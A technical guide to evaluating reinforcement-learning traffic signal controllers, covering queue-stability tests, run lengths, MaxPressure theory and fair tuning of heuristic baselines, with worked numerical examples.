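*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) has a useful set of 11 demand groups for a network, including north–south and east–west corridors, diagonal flows, traffic heading into or out of the centre, and a uniform spread. On a grid of 25 junctions, the main flows are about 2,000 vehicles an hour and the total is about 3,000 in every group, so the pattern varies while the volume stays roughly constant. That study used the groups for training, and an evaluator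 who borrows the idea should keep some patterns out of training.

At a single junction, the most important pattern to add is a surge on one turning movement. Kang and colleagues show that when left-turning traffic outgrows its only lane, the queue can spill into the neighbouring lane and block drivers going straight on, even though the learned controller adjusts the signal in response. An extra 100 vehicles an hour on one movement can therefore reduce the junction's throughput by far more than 100 vehicles an hour.

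**Length of the peak.** Training may have included the highest volume only briefly. Suppose that training at the example junction had also included half-hour peaks of 1,200 and 750 vehicles an hour. With a 90-second cycle, such a peak leaves a queue of about 130 vehicles. A two-hour peak keeps the flows within the training range but leaves a queue of about 520. Testing the longer peak shows how the policy behaves with queues longer than any in training.

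In a **sudden surge** test, demand jumps within minutes and soon returns to normal, as when a stadium empties. The test measures how quickly the controller reacts and recovers, but reveals little about how much sustained demand it can handle. Ceton's learned controller, for example, recovered well from a five-minute spike but failed under a sustained one-third increase in demand.

It is best to test these changes one at a time before combining them. If a test raises the volume, shifts the turning shares and lengthens the peak all at once, a failure can't be traced to any one of them.

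### Deciding whether queues are bounded

A network can be unstable even when its flows are below its service rates. Leahu and colleagues describe two servers that handle jobs in order of arrival, with each job needing six stages of service. On average, the arriving work would keep each server busy only 90 percent of the time, yet the queues grow without limit. Traffic signals are not built like this, but the example shows why an evaluator should run the controller rather than rely on v/c ratios alone.

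The formal definition of stability applies to an infinitely long run. In a finite run, the evaluator looks for a lasting upward trend in the total number of vehicles as a sign of instability. This test requires some care with the set-up.

Each entry road needs an unlimited reserve queue. Without one, the number of vehicles in the network levels off once the entry roads are full, even if demand is far above capacity. Arrival rates have to stay fixed during the run, because a daily profile such as Alsaqabi's falls after the peak and lets an overloaded controller catch up. *C-MP* applies an equivalent test, in which a controller is stable if as many vehicles leave as enter.

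The run also has to be long. At 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the example junction with its 60-second cycle receives about 42 vehicles an hour more than it can serve. Random arrivals make the total fluctuate as well, by roughly:

random variation = √(demand × time)

In 15 minutes the excess adds about 10 vehicles, while the random variation is about 20, so the trend is too small to see. In 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, the excess adds 117 vehicles and the random variation is 67. After eight hours the excess has added about 335 vehicles and the random variation is about 114, so even a single run is fairly convincing. If the excess were half as large, the run would have to be four times as long to be as convincing.

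The same rule applies just below capacity. *Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size*, a study of a simple single-server queue, finds that the run length must grow in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − load)² to keep the same relative precision. A run at 99 percent of capacity must therefore be 100 times as long as one at 90 percent. *Planning Queueing Simulations* gives formulas for estimating the necessary length before collecting any data.

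Starting a second run with a long queue is a good check. Under Mandjes and colleagues' definition, a stable system's queue tends to shrink whenever it is above some level. At 800 and 500 vehicles an hour, a 60-second cycle should clear an initial queue of 200 vehicles in about 42 minutes. If the queue stays near 200 under a learned controller, the controller can handle this demand only while queues stay short, and a test that began with empty roads would have missed this.

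Some simulations will not show clearly whether the queues are stable. *Queue-Based Random-Access Algorithms* (2013) simulated a radio network at 97 percent of its capacity, and the individual queues fluctuated so much that the trend was hard to see. Averaging them revealed distinct growth, but the paper cautions against drawing firm conclusions about stability from simulation alone. *The Transient Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) describes a formal test for cases where theory gives an upper limit on the average queue. Such a limit is usually not available for a neural signal controller, so the evaluator should label each demand stable, unstable or undecided, and use further computing time on the undecided ones.

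### The two Bristol studies

Researchers at the University of Bristol used this approach in two short studies in 2026. *Capacity Region Evaluation for Traffic Signal Control* compares a fixed-time controller with a deep Q-network at a single junction in the simulator SUMO. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible signal decision and chooses the best. The researchers fixed the arrival rates, checked whether the queues stayed bounded, and repeated this for other rates. The learned controller had the larger capacity region. It also had shorter travel times and queues at demands that both controllers could serve.

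Comparing the measured region with the theoretical maximum helps check the method. If the measured region is larger, the test has counted slowly growing queues as stable.

Fixed-time control is a weak baseline for this kind of test. At the example junction, a single plan with 30 and 20 seconds of green can serve any demands up to 950 and 633. A controller that moves green time freely within the same cycle can serve any pair of demands that adds up to less than 1,583, a region about twice as large. Nearly any controller that responds to traffic should therefore beat a single fixed plan on this measure.

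Song and colleagues' corridor study uses a stronger baseline, MaxPressure. The corridor has three junctions in a row, with one lane in each direction, and all traffic goes straight on. Two numbers describe the traffic, the demand in each direction of the main road and the demand on each side road. The study trained three kinds of PPO controller. In the centralised version, one policy observes the whole corridor and sets every signal. In the fully decentralised version, each junction has its own policy, which observes only that junction's traffic. In the parameter-sharing version, each junction also observes only its own traffic, but all junctions use the same policy.

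Training consisted of 500 simulations of 10,000 seconds each, all at 700 vehicles an hour on both axes. Song and colleagues suspected that training this close to MaxPressure's limit would help the policies generalise. They kept the policy with the highest reward and tested it at many combinations of main-road and side-road demand.

All three learned controllers were stable over a substantially larger region than MaxPressure. MaxPressure's region was also lopsided, with less room for main-road traffic, which Song and colleagues attribute to the number of signals that main-road drivers have to pass. The learned controllers did not have this weakness.

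MaxPressure's smaller region is consistent with its theoretical guarantee, which rests on assumptions that the Bristol simulations don't meet. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues, 2012) proves the guarantee for a closely related rule, assuming unlimited room on every road and no lost time when the signal changes. In the Bristol simulations, each change loses 2 seconds to amber, and the roads between junctions can fill up.

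The result is the best evidence so far that a policy can remain stable well beyond its training demand. Showing that training near capacity was the reason would require a comparison with policies trained in lighter traffic. The tests varied only the traffic volume and its balance between the two axes, so they don't show how the policy would handle turning traffic, long peaks or surges.

Song and colleagues compared travel times for the learned controllers at demands where the two axes totalled 1,400 vehicles an hour. Travel times were shortest under the centralised controller and only slightly longer under the fully decentralised one. The shared policy did worse as main-road traffic increased, probably because the middle junction has a different role from the two at the ends.

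They then used the shared policy on a corridor of 13 junctions, with 800 vehicles an hour travelling east, none travelling west and 100 in each direction on the side roads. With junctions 700 metres apart, about 57 percent of the eastbound vehicles passed all 13 signals without stopping. At a single junction 93 percent did so, and if the junctions acted independently, only 0.93¹³, or 39 percent, would pass all 13 without stopping. The corridor tested the policy on a new traffic pattern and a longer road, but at a much lighter load, because each junction received 1,000 vehicles an hour in total instead of the 2,800 used in training, even though the eastbound flow was higher.

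### Travel times inside and outside the shared region

Song and colleagues advise comparing travel times only where all the controllers are stable. This matters because when queues grow throughout a run, the average travel time depends on when the run ends. Suppose demand is 1,050 vehicles an hour, one controller can serve 1,000, and the other can serve all of it with an average delay of 30 seconds. Under the first controller, the growing queue adds about 90 seconds to this delay in a one-hour test and six minutes in a four-hour test. The second controller's average delay is therefore 75 percent lower in the short test and 92 percent lower in the long one, although the controllers and demand are the same.

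This is a good reason to leave such percentages out, but an evaluator still needs to know what happens at those demands. Real junctions become overloaded, and what the controller does then affects the city's traffic. A report limited to the shared region would also omit the most serious failure in the study. Ceton's clearest reversal came at 133 percent of training demand, which is outside that region because one version of MaxPressure was stable there and the learned controller was not.

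The solution is to report delay inside the shared region and queue growth outside it. The table gives both for the example junction, with a learned controller that behaves like the 60-second cycle and a heuristic that uses the 90-second one. The delays are invented, but the growth rates follow from the two capacities.

| Demand, main + side (vehicles per hour) | Average delay, learned | Average delay, heuristic | Queue growth per hour, learned | Queue growth per hour, heuristic |
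|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 + 500 | 24 s | 30 s | none | none |
| 1,000 + 625 | not compared | not compared | 42 vehicles | none |
| 1,200 + 750 | not compared | not compared | 367 vehicles | 261 vehicles |

The learned controller has a 20 percent advantage in the first row and a load failure in the second. Neither controller can keep up in the third row, but if demand falls back to 800 and 500 after an hour at the highest level, the queue clears in about 40 minutes under the heuristic and 78 under the learned controller. FHWA lists a similar measure for throughput, the time taken to process an equivalent volume.

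Some recent studies leave out oversaturated demand. Kwesiga and colleagues stop at a v/c ratio of 1.05, and Alsaqabi stays within capacity. Kang and colleagues say they did not consider oversaturated conditions, but their results suggest that some of their tests were oversaturated. They raised the volume from a moderate level, grade C on the Highway Capacity Manual's scale from A to F, to grade E, which is close to capacity. Throughput fell from 1.41 vehicles a second to 1.08 under the ordinary fixed-time signal, and from 1.43 to 1.20 under a learned controller that set only the signals. A junction that serves fewer vehicles when more arrive is overloaded, so queues were probably growing under both. The queues therefore need checking even when a study reports testing only below capacity.

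### Warm-up, recovery and number of runs

A simulation usually starts with empty roads, which makes the first minutes unrealistically easy. FHWA's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2004) requires analysts to exclude this warm-up period from the reported statistics. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, ran each test for two hours and discarded the first 15 minutes. A queue that forms in the warm-up still counts towards the total afterwards. Above capacity, the traffic never settles, so no warm-up is long enough to produce a meaningful average.

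Tests with a peak or surge need a recovery period, or the run ends while the worst-affected drivers are still waiting. In *A Micro-Simulation Study of the Generalized Proportional Allocation Traffic Signal Control* (2019), vehicles enter for an hour and the simulation continues until all of them have left. This gives every vehicle a complete travel time, but it understates recovery time because no new vehicles arrive while the queue clears. At the example junction, a 90-second cycle clears 130 waiting vehicles in under five minutes with no new arrivals, but takes 20 minutes if ordinary traffic keeps arriving. It is therefore better to return to ordinary demand, wait for the queue to settle, and then stop the arrivals and let the network empty.

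Every controller should handle the same vehicles, with the same departure times and routes. It is safest to generate the list of vehicles before the runs, because a shared random seed may stop producing identical traffic once the controllers make different decisions. Suppose five such lists give average delays of 40, 46, 52, 43 and 49 seconds under a heuristic and 37, 44, 49, 41 and 46 seconds under a learned controller. The learned controller is 2 or 3 seconds faster on every list, which is strong evidence of a small advantage. Treating the delays as unrelated samples would not establish a difference, because the two sets overlap heavily.

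For the number of runs, Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, recommend starting with four and then calculating:

runs needed = [t × standard deviation ÷ (tolerance × mean)]²

For four initial runs and 95 percent confidence, t is 3.182. In the example, the mean travel time is 32.7 minutes, the standard deviation is 1.46 and the tolerance is 5 percent. The formula gives 8.07, so the analyst needs nine runs.

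If the required number of runs is above 20, Wunderlich and colleagues advise looking for coding errors or unrealistic gridlock before running more simulations. That is sensible in a load sweep too, but near capacity the variation may well be real. Even a standard deviation of 15 percent of the mean requires 92 runs. Longer runs are often a better use of computing time than more runs, because every short run begins with empty roads and underestimates the queue.

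Testing a policy with more traffic seeds does not show whether its training run was lucky. Training starts from random settings, so two policies with the same design and training demand can end up with different capacities. Alsaqabi averaged the demand tests over five seeds, and Kwesiga and colleagues used ten runs per controller, but they trained only one model on each set of patterns. Song and colleagues selected their highest-reward policy, so their capacity regions may be larger than those from a typical training run.

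For a claim about a training method, a reasonable minimum would be five independently trained policies, each tested with ten traffic seeds. The evaluator should report each policy's capacity separately. If four are stable at 120 percent of training demand and the fifth is not, the average delay over all 50 runs is not typical of any of them. For a claim about one policy that a city intends to install, testing that policy alone is enough, as long as the test traffic differs from the traffic used to select it.

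## Choosing and tuning the heuristics used for comparison

The heuristic needs to be tuned as carefully as the learned policy. In an experiment with the traffic simulator *LightSim*, the average queue at a single junction under MaxPressure was 24.6 vehicles with a minimum green time of 5 seconds and 7.9 with a minimum of 15 seconds. A deep Q-network on the same traffic had an average queue of 5.2, which is 79 percent shorter than MaxPressure's with the 5-second minimum but only 34 percent shorter with the 15-second minimum.

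### Fixed-time, actuated and MaxPressure control

Fixed-time control is easy to reproduce and shows what a signal without detectors would achieve. But FHWA points out that most pre-timed signals switch between several plans during the day, so a single plan is a lower standard than normal practice. Some studies acknowledge that their plan is a weak baseline. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), for example, calls its fixed-time plan, which was not tuned to the demand, a "reference floor". Such a baseline is acceptable as long as readers don't mistake an improvement over it for an improvement over a well-run signal.

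Actuated control belongs in the comparison because it is the usual practice. Kwesiga and colleagues criticise the many studies that compare a learned controller mainly with fixed-time control. But actuated controllers can have very different settings. The one in *SIGMA* (2026) has a minimum green of 30 seconds and a maximum of 180, while the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2019) has 10 and 60. According to FHWA, the minimum green is meant to give a stopped driver time to get started and partly cross before the yellow.

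In heavy traffic, most greens run to their maximum length. At the example junction, with 5 seconds lost per phase, greens of 180 seconds give a total capacity of 1,849 vehicles an hour, and greens of 60 seconds give 1,754. In light traffic, shorter greens probably do better, because a 30-second minimum keeps the light green for an empty road.

The 2019 study also let its learned controller hold a green for 120 seconds, while its fixed-time and actuated baselines ended every green by 60 seconds. If both greens at the example junction ran for 120 seconds, capacity would be 1,824 vehicles an hour, 4 percent more than with 60-second greens. A learned controller could gain that much in heavy traffic from the longer limit alone.

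MaxPressure has a stability guarantee and has been hard to beat. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) says that earlier learned methods had not outperformed it. In *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, Levin (2023) lists 17 simulation studies that compared it with other methods under realistic conditions, and 14 of them found that it was an improvement.

One of the exceptions is a study of five junctions in Salt Lake City, where optimised fixed-time and actuated signals did better than MaxPressure. In another study that Levin cites, actuated signals did better while the network was uncongested, but MaxPressure was better at reducing queues under congestion. The heuristics can therefore have their own crossover load. An evaluator who keeps only the best one at the training demand may have a weak baseline at the test demand, so all three heuristics should be run throughout the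 load sweep.

### The MaxPressure theorem

The theorem concerns feasible demand. A demand is feasible if some division of green time satisfies this condition for every movement in the network at once:

flow on the movement < saturation flow × share of time with a green light

MaxPressure keeps the long-run average of the total queue below a finite limit at every demand strictly inside the capacity region. No controller can do so when demand is outside the region. The theorem does not cover demands exactly on the boundary.

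Al Asif and colleagues outline the proof, which Pravin Varaiya published in 2013. It tracks the sum of the squares of all the queues, a quadratic Lyapunov function that gives long queues extra weight. Suppose again that ten vehicles wait on the main road and nine on the road beyond it, while six wait on a side road with an empty exit. Moving one vehicle along the main road changes 10² + 9² into 9² + 10², so the sum stays the same. Releasing one vehicle from the side road changes 6² into 5², so the sum falls by 11. The larger the difference between the queues before and after the junction, the more the sum falls. MaxPressure therefore chooses the phase that reduces the sum most, apart from a remainder of limited size.

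The next step compares MaxPressure with an imaginary timetable. Because the demand is feasible, some timetable gives every movement slightly more green than it needs, and under it the sum of squares tends to fall whenever queues are long. MaxPressure makes the best choice at every step, so it does at least as well:

expected change in the sum of squares ≤ K − ε × total queue

K is a constant that accounts for the arrivals and departures within one step, and ε is a positive number that depends on the spare capacity. When the total queue is longer than K ÷ ε, the right-hand side is negative and the sum of squares tends to shrink, which is the negative drift in the proof.

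The sum of squares cannot fall below zero, so over a long run its total decrease cannot exceed its total increase by more than its starting value. The average total queue is therefore at most K ÷ ε, plus a term for the initial queue that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

As demand approaches the boundary, ε approaches zero and the limit K ÷ ε rises, so the guarantee allows very long queues. It doesn't ensure short delays either. Levin adds that a fixed-time plan with the right green shares would serve the same demands, but an engineer would have to know the demand to find them. MaxPressure reaches suitable shares by reacting to the queues. This makes it a suitable baseline for testing a learned controller at unfamiliar loads, because the ideal rule doesn't depend on a training demand.

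The proof relies on a simplified road network:

- A vehicle that leaves one queue joins the next without any travel time.
- Every road has unlimited room.
- Each turning movement has its own queue, so drivers turning left never block those going straight on.
- Average arrival rates and turning shares stay constant, and the controller knows the turning shares.
- Changing phase takes no time.

Rush hours violate the fourth assumption. Levin also notes that nobody has established the guarantee for the most realistic models, which simulate how each driver follows the car in front. In tests at high load, the assumptions about room and switching time cause the most problems.

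### Roads that fill up

Vehicles cannot use a green light towards a full road. *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) proves that MaxPressure, which it calls back-pressure, can choose such a green even when another phase could move traffic.

Their counterexample has two competing movements, from road A to road B and from road C to road D. Suppose that 30 vehicles wait on A and B is full at 20, while 10 wait on C and D holds 12 of a possible 100. Subtracting the vehicles on the exit road from those on the entry road gives 10 for the first movement and −2 for the second, so A gets the green. No vehicle can enter B, and C has a red light, so no traffic moves and queues grow on both A and C. If the queues reach back to other junctions, the blockage spreads, and in the worst case vehicles block one another in a loop that never clears.

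Gregoire and colleagues replace the queue length with a pressure between 0 for an empty road and 1 for a full one. Their simulations used these settings:

pressure = [q ÷ 200 + (2 − s ÷ 200) × (q ÷ s)²] ÷ (1 + q ÷ s), up to a maximum of 1

Here q is the number of vehicles on the road and s is the number it can hold. The fuller the road, the more pressure each additional vehicle adds. On nearly empty roads, each vehicle adds about the same pressure regardless of road length, and the rule behaves like ordinary MaxPressure.

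If A and C each have room for 40 vehicles, the pressures are 0.66 on A, 1 on B, 0.13 on C and 0.07 on D. The pressure difference from A to B is no longer positive, so C gets the green and traffic keeps moving. Gregoire and colleagues prove that the new rule never leaves a junction idle when some phase could serve traffic, as long as ties go to a phase that can move a vehicle.

They tested both rules in SUMO on a network with one-lane and two-lane roads, during the morning peak of an invented city. With 10,000 inhabitants, both rules and a fixed-time plan performed about equally. With 27,000, the two rules were still equal and beat the fixed-time plan, which the researchers had deliberately not optimised. With 33,000 and 39,000, the capacity-aware rule did better than ordinary MaxPressure. At 39,000, the average time vehicles had spent in the network kept climbing under ordinary MaxPressure.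 At one junction, ordinary MaxPressure kept giving green to a left turn into a full one-lane road while drivers going straight on had to wait.

A load sweep that used only ordinary MaxPressure on this network would show a learned controller's advantage growing at the loads where the heuristic wastes green time. An evaluator should therefore include a capacity-aware version on any network where roads fill up. That version has a weaker guarantee, because queues can still grow without bound even if it never stands idle. According to Al Asif and colleagues, another variant, which gives more weight to vehicles near the junction, has been proven stable when roads inside the network have limited room and the entries have unlimited room.

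### Time lost in switching

The theorem assumes that changing phase loses no time, so the rule includes no penalty for doing it. The LightSim study measured the effect of this omission. LightSim divides each road into short cells and models traffic as a fluid. In each second, the flow from one cell to the next is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can accept. By default, drivers start without delay and arrivals are regular. An optional mode adds 2 seconds of start-up time after each red light and makes arrivals random.

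With that mode switched on, each change of phase costs 7 seconds: 3 of yellow, 2 with every light red and 2 for starting up. If the controller switches at every opportunity, its green share is:

green share = minimum green ÷ (minimum green + dead time)

A 5-second green gives a share of 5 ÷ 12, or 42 percent, and a 15-second green gives 15 ÷ 22, or 68 percent. At the example junction's saturation flow of 1,900 vehicles an hour, the capacities are about 790 and 1,300 vehicles an hour.

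The table shows the results for a single junction over one hour. The figures with lost time are averages of five runs.

| Controller | Average delay, default mode | Average delay, with lost time | Vehicles served, with lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure, 5-second minimum green | 1.1 s | 40.7 s | 3,271 |
| MaxPressure, 15-second minimum green | 0.0 s | 0.5 s | 3,549 |
| MaxPressure that weighs the cost of switching | 1.6 s | 1.4 s | 3,549 |
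| Fixed-time, 30-second greens | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | 3,547 |

With lost time, the 5-second version served 278 fewer vehicles than the 15-second version on comparable traffic, so it was overloaded at a demand that an ordinary timetable could handle. The overload probably makes itself worse, because when both queues are long and nearly equal, a few seconds of green can make the other queue the longer one, and the controller switches again, losing more time.

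The delays are not forecasts for a real street. *LightSim* warns that its delays often differ from SUMO's by a factor of about ten, and recommends using the simulator to rank controllers.

The third version in the table changes phase only when the gain in pressure exceeds the loss from switching. Al Asif and colleagues describe a similar rule, which favours the current phase by a margin that depends on the lost time. Its designers proved that it keeps the stability guarantee despite the switching delay. The guarantee can also hold with some machine learning, as in *Learning the max pressure control*, where Wang, Feng and Liu use reinforcement learning to adjust the rule's weights.

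A comparison can be unfair even when every controller has the same minimum green. LightSim's deep Q-network could switch every 5 seconds, but training in effect tuned its greens to about 20 seconds in one direction and 17.5 in the other. MaxPressure with the same 5-second minimum cannot adapt in this way, so somebody has to choose a longer minimum for it.

Lost time also reduced the learned controllers' lead over the 15-second version, even though the researchers had retrained them with lost time. The deep Q-network's lead fell from 34 to 21 percent. A PPO controller's lead fell from 13 to 3 percent, or 0.3 vehicles in the average queue, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.2 across its five training runs. *LightSim* reports that both learned controllers consistently beat every heuristic, but the evidence for PPO with lost time is too weak to support that.

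No single minimum green is best everywhere. Al Asif and colleagues tested six versions of MaxPressure on a grid of 64 junctions, with decision intervals from 6 to 24 seconds in 3-second steps. The interval had a large effect on delay under every version, and the best interval differed substantially between versions. They tested only one demand, 56 percent of saturation, but the best interval probably changes with load as well.

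### Tuning for the training demand and for the test demand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computing time as the new method, and stating the budget. In its example of such a statement, every algorithm had 30 tuning runs across three traffic scenarios, then a final test on five traffic seeds not used in tuning. Separate seeds keep both the baseline and the new method from being credited for settings that happened to suit the test traffic. If an evaluator tries a hundred MaxPressure settings on the test traffic, the best one may have won partly by luck.

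For tests above the training range, the evaluator also has to decide which demand to tune the heuristic for. A fair rule is to report two versions at every test demand:

1. The heuristic with the settings that work best at the training demand, left unchanged.
2. The heuristic with settings retuned for the test demand.

The first version shows how the heuristic and the frozen policy compare if traffic grows and nobody adjusts either. The second shows whether a simple rule could handle the heavier traffic at all, and so whether a city would do better to retime its signals than to keep the learned controller.

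Webster's formula, a standard method for fixed-time plans, shows how much the choice can matter:

cycle length = (1.5 × lost time per cycle + 5) ÷ (1 − total demand ÷ saturation flow)

The lost time at the example junction is 10 seconds per cycle. The formula gives a cycle of 63 seconds for the training demand of 800 and 500 vehicles an hour, and 138 seconds for 1,000 and 625. The table compares both plans at the higher demand with a learned controller that behaves like the 60-second cycle.

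| Controller at 1,000 + 625 vehicles per hour | Total capacity (vehicles per hour) | Queue growth per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 1,583 | 42 vehicles |
| Fixed-time plan for the training demand | 1,600 | 25 vehicles |
| Fixed-time plan for the test demand | 1,762 | none |

If the unchanged plan were the only baseline, the test would show two overloaded controllers with similar queues, and a reader might conclude that the junction had run out of capacity. The retuned plan shows that the junction still had capacity and that the learned controller has a load failure.

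Reporting only the retuned baseline is also a mistake, because a learned controller may lose to a freshly retimed signal and still handle growing traffic much better than the old timings would have. Kwesiga and colleagues retimed their actuated signal for each test pattern, with the same minimum green and clearance times as the learned controller, which makes the learned controller's wins convincing. But it also means that when the model trained on pattern A fell behind on pattern D, it was being compared with timings made for D. A run on pattern D with the actuated signal still set for pattern A would have shown whether the model at least did better than the old timings.

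Retuning a heuristic for the test demand also gives it information that the frozen policy lacks. To compare the methods when both can prepare for the new traffic, the evaluator should retrain the policy too, as Ceton did for higher volumes.

Some heuristics retune themselves. *CVLight* (2021) includes a version of Webster's method that periodically recalculates its timings from the latest traffic. This makes it a useful comparison for a frozen policy, because no engineer has to retune it when demand rises. It still has settings to choose, and *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* lists three: how much recent traffic to use, the shortest cycle allowed, and the longest cycle allowed.

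The maximum cycle length becomes decisive near capacity, where Webster's formula gives increasingly long cycles. At 1,200 and 750 vehicles an hour, total demand exceeds the saturation flow, so the formula gives a negative cycle length. At such loads, the evaluator can instead set a maximum cycle length and search for the green split that gives the highest throughput.

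## Reading a failure in the queue measurements

A load failure usually shows in the queues before it shows in average delay. The earliest sign is vehicles left over at the end of a green phase. Later signs are a total queue that keeps rising, queues that block other junctions, an approach that hardly gets served, and a slow recovery after the peak.

### From leftover queues to a failed recovery

A cycle failure occurs when a green ends before the waiting queue has cleared. Analysts can detect it by recording the queue at the start of red, as *13.6 Unmet Demand* in the Texas Department of Transportation's manual recommends.

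Cycle failures are common well below capacity. At the example junction with its 60-second cycle, a main-road demand of 800 vehicles an hour averages 13.3 arrivals per cycle, and the green can serve 15.8. If vehicles arrive at random, 16 or more arrive in 27 percent of cycles. The leftover vehicles clear over the next few cycles, so the queue stays bounded. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, which is above the road's capacity, the share is 60 percent. A rising share of cycle failures is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the queue is unstable. A learned controller may also cut a green short on purpose and return to the same phase soon afterwards, so counting how many greens each vehicle waits through is fairer.

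Next, the evaluator should check whether the queue keeps returning to a low level. A stable queue does, even if its peaks are high. If each low point is higher than the last, the queue is probably growing. The evaluator should plot the total queue as well as the individual queues, because individual queues can mislead when a controller clears one group at a time, as happened in the radio network in *Queue-Based Random-Access Algorithms*.

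Spillback spreads the problem to other junctions. Its clearest sign is a green during which few vehicles leave although many are waiting, because the road ahead is full. Throughput may then fall as demand rises. The longest queue can also be far from the cause. FHWA describes an evening peak on Sunrise Boulevard in Rancho Cordova, California, when demand exceeded capacity at the three northernmost junctions and the queue stretched back along the whole section, which is almost three miles long and has 11 signals.

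An average over the whole junction can look good while one approach gets too little green. In an FHWA example of two crossing streets, three of the four approaches carry 1,000 cars an hour and the fourth carries 100. Minimising total delay would give nearly two thirds of the green to the street with 2,000 cars an hour, which might cause congestion on the busy approach of the other street. A reward based on total delay pushes a learned controller towards the same split.

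*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* shows that average travel time can improve even when delay rises at many of the approaches where vehicles enter the network. The study simulated an hour of traffic at 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, with incidents blocking some lanes. In one comparison, MaxPressure also counted vehicles stopped further upstream than it normally measures, and average travel time fell by 41 seconds. But when the researchers grouped vehicles by entry approach, total delay had clearly risen at 27 of the 67 approaches and clearly fallen at only 2.

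*Sim2Signal* (2026) reports how unevenly controllers serve the approaches. At one junction, two learned controllers each served 1,374 vehicles, with average travel times of 127.3 and 129.5 seconds. The spread in vehicles served across approaches was 682 under the first controller and 154 under the second. The first controller may have starved some approaches despite its slightly better average, but this is hard to tell from the spread. Approaches with unequal demand have unequal counts even under perfect control. If both controllers had served all the traffic, each approach would have had the same count under both. A better measure is the demand on each approach minus the number of vehicles served there.

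After the peak, the time needed to clear the queue is:

recovery time = queue ÷ (service rate − new demand)

A queue of 300 vehicles clears in an hour if the junction serves 1,800 vehicles an hour and demand falls to 1,500. If blocked roads have cut the service rate to 1,600, clearing takes three hours. If they have cut it to 1,500, the queue never clears, although the same signals could handle that demand on empty roads. FHWA describes this as prolonged congestion, in which demand has to stay well below the reduced capacity for a long time before the queues clear. Two controllers with the same queue at the end of a peak can therefore take very different times to recover.

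### Why a one-hour test can miss the growth

Suppose demand is 1,900 vehicles an hour and a controller serves 1,800. The queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour while this demand lasts. A driver who arrives after one hour waits 200 seconds for the queue ahead, and one who arrives after three hours waits 600 seconds. The table leaves out the ordinary delay at red lights.

| Length of run | Queue at the end | Average queue | Average delay from the overload |
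|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 50 | 100 s |
| 3 hours | 300 | 150 | 300 s |
| 8 hours | 800 | 400 | 800 s |

An average queue of 50 vehicles over one hour does not by itself indicate a failure. The simple random queue used earlier to explain spare capacity is stable, yet it averages 49 vehicles at 98 percent of capacity. Only the longer runs can distinguish an unstable queue from a stable one, because the unstable queue's average keeps rising instead of settling.

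A short test can rank the wrong controller first. Suppose the overloaded controller has an ordinary delay of 20 seconds, and a heuristic serves all 1,900 vehicles at an average delay of 90 seconds. After half an hour, the overloaded controller's average delay is 70 seconds, so it appears 22 percent better than the heuristic. Its average then rises to 120 seconds after one hour and 320 seconds after three.

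### Estimating the slope and its uncertainty

Wieland, Pasupathy and Schmeiser (2003), in *Queueing-Network Stability*, start from a relation that holds for any queueing network:

growth rate = arrival rate − departure rate

In a traffic simulation, arrivals have to include vehicles still waiting to enter, and departures are completed trips. Both rates are random, so even a stable queue has a slope above or below zero in any finite run.

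Wieland and colleagues give an example of a test that divides one run into ten equal parts and averages the number in the network over each part. It discards the first part, because a run that starts empty always shows some growth. It then subtracts the average for the second part from the average for the last. If the difference is more than 2.63 times the standard deviation of the nine remaining averages, the test classifies the network as unstable. They use averages because the count at a single moment can be far from normally distributed, which would invalidate the threshold.

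They offer the test as a basis for discussion and do not claim that it performs well. One weakness is that growth in the queue also increases the standard deviation. If the queue rises in a straight line without noise, the difference is 2.92 standard deviations, only just above the threshold, so a little noise can hide a real trend.

Several independent runs avoid this problem. Suppose that each run lasts four hours. The evaluator discards the first hour, subtracts the average queue in the second hour from the average in the fourth, and divides by the two hours between them. Five runs might give slopes of 62, 118, 97, 141 and 82 vehicles per hour. Their mean is 100 and their standard deviation is 31. The margin of error is:

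margin = t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of runs)

For five runs and 95 percent confidence, t is 2.776, so the margin is 38. The slope lies between 62 and 138 vehicles an hour, and the queue is clearly growing.

Fitting a line through the minute-by-minute readings of a single run gives a reasonable slope, but standard regression software would report far too narrow a confidence interval. By default, the software assumes that the readings are independent. A queue that is long now will still be long a minute later, so 240 readings contain much less information than 240 independent measurements.

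The evaluator should repeat the calculation for each approach. Wieland and colleagues note that if only one station in a network is unstable, its growth is easier to detect in its own data than in the total. A side road that gains 30 vehicles an hour has 90 extra after three hours, which is obvious on that road but easy to miss in a total that normally varies by 100. With many approaches, however, one or two may show growth by chance, so the evaluator should check a suspicious approach in new runs.

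### Slow growth or a long but bounded queue

Just below capacity, a stable queue can look unstable for hours. In the simple random queue with a capacity of 1,800 vehicles an hour and a demand of 1,782, the long-run average is 99 vehicles and the standard deviation is about the same. A run that starts with empty roads climbs towards that average for many hours. In the first hours it cannot be told apart from a queue at a demand of 1,810, which will never stop growing.

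A longer run helps distinguish a bounded queue from an unstable one because the growth of a bounded queue slows down. If the queue's slope is much smaller in the second half of a run than in the first, the queue may be settling. If the slope stays the same after the evaluator doubles the length of the run, the queue is probably unstable. Starting some runs with a long queue, as in the load sweep, gives a second check.

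A network may be unstable even when a test finds no growth in its queues. The formal test of Mandjes and colleagues assumes stability until the simulated queue exceeds a level that a stable system would rarely reach, and a shorter queue does not confirm that assumption. Wieland and colleagues point out that queues do not change abruptly when demand passes capacity, so almost any test of this kind will be wrong more than half the time for some networks that are only just unstable.

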